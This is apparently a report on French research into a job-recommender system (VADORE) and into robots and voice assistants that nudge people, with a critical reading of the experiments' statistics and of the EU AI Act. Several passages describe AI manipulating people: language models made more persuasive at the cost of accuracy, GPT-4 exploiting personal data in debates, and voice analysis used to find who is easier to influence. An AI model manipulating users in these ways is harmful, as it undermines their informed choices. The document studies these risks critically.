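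XGBoost and the first VADORE use different techniques to predict the same thing, and they performed about equally well. Most of the later improvement therefore seems to come from changing what the software predicts. Giving more weight to stated criteria, which had helped in 2022, made VADORE.2 worse, perhaps because VADORE.2 already took them into account.

The 91% is less certain than it looks because the optimum depends on estimates made from 1,752 applications. At the rates in the table, about 30 of these would have led to a job. VADORE.2's own score was also one of the inputs to the estimates.

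The absolute hiring rates are low too. By these estimates, an email with ten VADORE.2 recommendations leads to a hire for about one in 800 people who open it, compared with one in 3,100 for the criteria-based system. A weekly email might lead to more hires, but some of the people hired would have found work anyway.

### From clicks to jobs

To find out whether recommendations help people into work sooner, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't receive them and records of who found a job. Clicks and applications are not enough. Clicking on a vacancy takes little effort, and people may do it out of curiosity. An application may replace another that the person would have sent that day, and if it succeeds, the job might otherwise have gone to someone else on the unemployment register.

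*Directing job search* (Behaghel and Gurgand, 2020) registered the plan for a separate French experiment covering about 1.2 million job seekers and 40,000 establishments. The main analysis, *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024), covers about 800,000 of those job seekers. Some 500,000 received emails recommending particular firms, and the others formed a control group. The recommendations came from La Bonne Boîte, a public website that predicts which firms are likely to hire, whether or not they have advertised jobs.

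The emails raised the rate at which people found short-term jobs by 1%. If 200 people in a group of 1,000 would have found such a job without the emails, about 202 would have found one with them.

An application to a recommended firm was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as one to the average firm on the site. But the emails raised the share of recommended firms that people applied to by only about one percentage point, to around 7%, and only one in 143 of the extra applications led to a job. Good recommendations can therefore have little effect on employment. VADORE recommends specific open vacancies, which may attract more applications, but its email experiments could not show whether more people found work.

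VADORE's success could also cause what economists call congestion, where too many people pursue the same jobs. If it sends 500 people to one attractive vacancy, at least 499 will not get the job, and the estimated chance of being hired that put the vacancy at the top of their lists will be wrong. Behaghel and colleagues tried to limit congestion by spreading their recommendations across firms. They also cite a Danish study that found considerable displacement, with some people gaining at others' expense, when most job seekers in a local market received advice.

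Other vacancies get no applicants. Nathan, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *JoLA*, trained a recommender to avoid leaving out these "orphan" vacancies. They tested it on public data from the job site CareerBuilder. In the smaller dataset, the share of vacancies recommended to at least eight people rose from 35% to 64%, but the share of people whose ten recommendations included a job they had applied for fell from 55% to 49%. That trade-off may suit a public employment service, which has to serve everyone, but the test used past applications and could not measure hires. The orphan problem is also worse in public employment data than in these datasets.

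### The trial at scale

VADORE's current trial is designed to measure both employment and congestion. Nathan (2025), in *Testing Recommender System with jobseekers in France*, describes a plan for about 500,000 job seekers in Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes. The team divided the region into 3,060 micro-markets, each a group of related occupations and places where people tend to compete for the same jobs. It sorted these into 765 sets of four similar markets, and within each set a random draw gave one market to each of four treatments:

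| Treatment | Share of job seekers who receive weekly emails |
|---|---|
| VADORE, high exposure | 90% |
| VADORE, low exposure | 25% |
| France Travail's existing system | 25% |
| Control | None |

A second draw determines who gets the emails within each market. Each email lists ten jobs. Five are the best available for that person, and the other five are good matches that earlier emails did not include. France Travail tells recipients that the emails are unrelated to their obligation to look for work.

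The people who don't receive emails are as important to the trial as those who do. Suppose recipients in a 25% market find work faster than non-recipients in the same market. If the non-recipients do as well as people in the control markets, the recommendations have probably created a real gain. If they do worse, recipients have taken some of the jobs that non-recipients would have got. Comparing the 25% and 90% markets shows whether the benefit shrinks as more people receive similar advice.

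The emails began on 19 February 2025 and were due to run until the end of that year. The researchers planned to track people's employment, earnings, benefits and time unemployed, whether their new jobs last more than six months, and how quickly employers fill their vacancies. The trial's registered end date is 31 December 2026. Vadore's overview describes the trial as under way and gives no results.

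The team also plans to help employers recruit. J-PAL's *Recommender System in the Labor-Market* describes a trial in which the software will suggest candidates to France Travail advisers who draw up shortlists for firms. The researchers will check whether it ranks women or people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods too low, and whether it suggests the same few candidates too often.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the AI Act classifies systems that target job advertisements or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The rules for these systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The tool for advisers appears to fall under those rules. Whether VADORE's emails to job seekers do is less clear, and may depend on whether they count as targeted job advertisements.

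## Machines that influence people's choices: Laurence Devillers's work on nudges

Bad Nudge Bad Robot, another project that DATAIA supported, was about machines that make suggestions aloud, whereas VADORE sends its suggestions by email. Laurence Devillers led it with her team, which studied emotion in spoken conversation at LIMSI, a CNRS computing laboratory that later became part of LISN. The economists Grazia Cecere, Fabrice Le Guel and Serge Pajak joined from RITM, another Paris-Saclay laboratory. According to RITM's *Bad Nudge-Bad Robot*, the team thought that devices such as Google Home could become a way of influencing people, and that nobody was regulating or evaluating them.

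Many of the same people continued the work under HUMAAINE, Devillers's research chair. The ANR gave the chair €595,084, according to RITM, and Université Paris-Saclay says that chairs of this kind ran for four years. The researchers planned to have a robot nudge several groups of people, some more vulnerable than others, and to use the results to develop tools for evaluating nudges.

DATAIA's share of the results is hard to establish. The chair's two main papers on adults acknowledge HUMAAINE's grant but do not mention DATAIA. The earlier experiment on children was more likely part of the DATAIA project, because the economists' paper on it has "Bad nudge" in the title.

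### What a nudge is, and what speech adds

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably shifts what people choose, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized the term in a 2008 book. Polytechnique Insights' *Why there is no scientific consensus on the nudge* gives the example of the little fly in the urinals at Amsterdam's airport, which is said to have improved men's aim and saved the cleaners work.

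Defaults are a more serious example. A health service can ask people to book a vaccination, or it can book everyone in and let them cancel. The philosopher Calboli (2022) points out in *Robot nudgers. What About Transparency?* that more people get vaccinated when they are booked in automatically, although everyone has the same options. Nudges can also work against the person. Thaler and Sunstein use the word "sludge" for friction that makes a good decision harder, such as a needlessly complicated form.

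Readers can go back over a printed form, but listeners have to remember the options a machine reads out. This seems to affect what people buy. *Splurging with Alexa*, by Park, Han and Sela, reports eleven studies in which shoppers were more likely to choose an expensive upgrade when they ordered through a voice assistant than through a screen or by text. The researchers argue that talking to the assistant takes mental effort, which makes people worse at weighing the cost but not the benefits. The effect was weaker when shoppers talked to a human.

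A talking machine could also adapt its approach to each person, whereas the vaccination default is the same for keen and hesitant people. It can seem to have feelings too. If a robot sounds disappointed when someone refuses, the refusal may feel rude, even though the robot has nothing at stake.

### The experiment at a primary school

The team began by studying children. *Nudges with conversational agents and social robots* (Ali Mehenni, Kobylyanskaya and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with 91 French-speaking pupils aged 5 to 10 at a private primary school. A humanoid robot (Pepper), an adapted Google Home speaker and a human each tried to influence the children's decisions in a game about social preferences, the economists' term for how much people care about what others get. In the first results, the robot and the speaker influenced the children more than the human did.

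The result is striking, but the sample is small. If the groups were equal, each agent spoke to about 30 children, all from one school. Five-year-olds and ten-year-olds may respond very differently to a robot, so a chance difference in the ages of the groups could have affected the result. A robot's novelty might also make it more persuasive at a first meeting than after a month in the house.

Some outside support comes from researchers at the University of Plymouth, who reported in 2018 that children went along with what robots told them and adults did not. Justine Cassell, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, told TNW (2018) that the study was "not well carried out", partly because it had not made the same comparisons for children as for adults. The Saclay experiment at least compared how children responded to the machines and to a human.

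The team also wanted to build an automatic system that would adapt its nudges to the user. It recorded the children, labelled their emotions, interest and understanding, and tested whether software could detect these states from the sound of their voices. Hugues Ali Mehenni's doctoral thesis, *Nudges in human-machine interaction* (2023), continued this work by modelling an agent that tailors its nudges to each person. The project was therefore studying the dangers of such machines while also working out how to build one. This can be justified, because a tool for evaluating personalised nudges needs examples to evaluate, but the same methods would be useful to a company that wanted to sell things.

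### Adults and green habits

For the experiments with adults, the team moved to the Collège des Bernardins, a theology faculty and cultural centre in Paris. An agent asked people how willing they were, on a scale from 1 to 5, to adopt environmental habits such as buying an electric car. Later it gave them a reason for or against the habit and repeated the question.

Kalashnikova, Pajak and colleagues (2022), in *Corpus Design for Studying Linguistic Nudges in Human-Computer Spoken Interactions*, tried this on 49 visitors over two days in December 2021. They concluded that a machine can influence people as much as a human can. The evidence for this is slight, because the six groups had only about eight people each and the paper has no tests of whether the differences could be due to chance. The paper also measured influence poorly. It compared the agents by the standard deviation of the changes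 in people's answers, which shows how much the changes varied from person to person. An agent that persuaded everybody to move up by exactly one point would have had a standard deviation of zero.

*Linguistic Nudges and Verbal Interaction with Robots, Smart-Speakers, and Humans* (Kalashnikova, Vasilescu and Devillers, 2024) reports the larger experiment, which covered 98 people and seven habits. Participants first gave their ratings in a written survey, then talked to a Pepper robot, a Google Home speaker or one of three women from the research team. All the agents used the same script. Researchers operated the two machines, which could not answer questions on their own.

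Some participants heard reasons to adopt the habits and others heard reasons not to. One message in favour of French green beans told people they were already among "the most responsible citizens". The opposing message warned that pesticides used on the beans could enter the body and cause cognitive and respiratory problems.

The table gives p-values for the four habits on which at least one agent had an effect. A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as statistically significant.

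| Habit | Human | Robot | Smart speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying French or imported green beans | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.34 |
| Buying an electric car | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.19 |
| Using tote bags | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Using an electric scooter | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.0005 |

The human changed people's answers on four questions, and each machine changed them on two, counting the speaker's borderline result for tote bags. No agent had a clear effect on the other three habits, which were eating less meat, making cleaning products at home and taking the train. Kalashnikova and colleagues conclude that the human was more influential than the machines, the reverse of the result with children.

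The figures don't really support that conclusion. The robot's results are stronger than the human's on beans and cars, and the speaker's result is stronger on scooters. Three agents and seven habits made 21 tests, so about one would fall below 0.05 by luck alone. A standard correction divides 0.05 by 21, which gives a threshold of about 0.0024. None of the human's results pass, and only two others do, the robot's on beans and the speaker's on scooters. The groups also differed in size, and small p-values are easier to get in larger groups. To find out whether one agent is more persuasive than another, the team would have needed to compare the changes in the groups directly.

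Every participant heard nudges, so there was no control group that answered the questions twice without them. Some people may have changed their ratings because they were now speaking to an agent instead of filling in a form. Kalashnikova and colleagues suggest that people gave high ratings in the survey to look like good citizens, then lowered them once the agent had made a less green answer seem acceptable. That would explain why messages against the habits changed answers on three questions, while messages in favour changed answers on only two.

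Emotional messages worked better than factual ones. Four of the eight messages that relied on fear, pride or humour had a significant effect, compared with one of the six that gave people something to think about. The people whose answers changed had sounded less confident early in the conversation, and more interested once the nudges began. If larger studies confirm this, a machine that could detect these differences in people's voices could identify who is easier to influence.

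Participants also lost interest in both machines when the nudges started, and the speaker irritated them. The researchers attributed this to disappointment that the devices could not do what people expected. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about machines that can hold a conversation.

### When the machine can answer back

Language models have since removed that limitation, and other researchers have tested them on far more people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues in writing with 19 models. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when told how to argue. The most successful approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make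 them less accurate.

Tailoring arguments to the individual, the danger that most concerned the Saclay team, made much less difference in that study. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When the researchers gave GPT-4 facts such as its opponent's age and politics, the opponent's odds of moving towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. Hackenburg's evidence is stronger on this point because the sample is much larger, but neither study used speech or tried to read people's emotions.

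These experiments also tested arguments, which many philosophers would not call nudges. Calboli's definition excludes messages that only give people relevant information. By that standard, telling someone that an electric car costs 25% less to maintain is ordinary persuasion, and several of the messages at the Bernardins were not nudges, though flattering people about their civic virtue would still count as one.

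### The ethics committee and the AI Act

Devillers was a member of the CNPEN, France's national pilot committee for digital ethics, when it prepared an opinion on chatbots and voice assistants. CNPEN's *Ethical issues of conversational agents* (2022) treats them separately from other AI because they use language, and considers how they might change the way people speak. Earlier, in 2017, the standards association of the IEEE, an international engineering organisation, set up a committee on "ethically driven nudging" by robots and other autonomous systems.

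The AI Act goes further and has banned some manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use techniques that people cannot consciously perceive or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. It applies only if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It has the same condition of actual or likely significant harm, but does not require a hidden or deceptive technique.

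Most commercial nudges would not meet these conditions. Suppose a voice assistant always reads out the most expensive coffee first. Some customers will pay more than they would on a website, and the research on voice shopping suggests they will think less about the price. But they have not been deceived, and losing a few euros is not significant harm. The Act's preamble adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

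The bans would be much more likely to cover a companion robot that persuaded a lonely person to hand over their savings by pretending to be hurt. They might also cover a talking toy that got children to do something dangerous. Many cases between these and the coffee probably fall outside the bans, including small purchases that add up over years. EU consumer law covers some of them because it forbids misleading and aggressive selling even when the harm is not significant.

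The Act also requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, but it has no general rule that the system must disclose an attempt to influence them.

### Where help becomes manipulation

One objection to regulating nudges is that nobody can avoid them. A form or a voice assistant has to list one option first, and a health service has to choose whether people book their own vaccination appointments or cancel ones already made for them. If all of these are nudges, a rule against nudging makes no sense, and a rule against bad nudging requires some way to recognise it.

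Devillers and her co-authors suggested a distinction in the 2022 paper, as a question for later work. A nudge that makes people stop and think may help them decide and leave them free to disagree, while one that works on automatic reactions might count as "only manipulative". They also expected the automatic kind to be more effective. If they are right, a designer who tests several versions and keeps the most effective one will tend to end up with the more doubtful kind.

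The distinction is useful but too strict. The fly in the urinal, for example, works on an automatic reaction but does not seem to manipulate anyone. Calboli explains the difference by what people can notice. A man can see the fly, guess its purpose and aim elsewhere. People who find a vaccination appointment already booked can see the booking, but they will struggle to tell how much it affected their decision. Many scholars want some form of disclosure for nudges of that kind.

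Disclosure is harder with a machine that adapts. A journalist or regulator can examine a default and object to it because it is the same for everyone, whereas a personalised conversation may happen only once. Calboli also points out that a robot could adjust the disclosure to each user and measure how different combinations of nudge and disclosure affect behaviour. A company could use those measurements to find the warning that reduces its sales the least.

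An outside check would therefore need to examine the conversations themselves. Natalia Kalashnikova worked on this in her doctoral thesis, *Towards detection of nudges in Human-Human and Human-Machine interactions* (2024). The earlier plan for the thesis was to recognise nudges automatically from how the two speakers' words, voices and emotions align.
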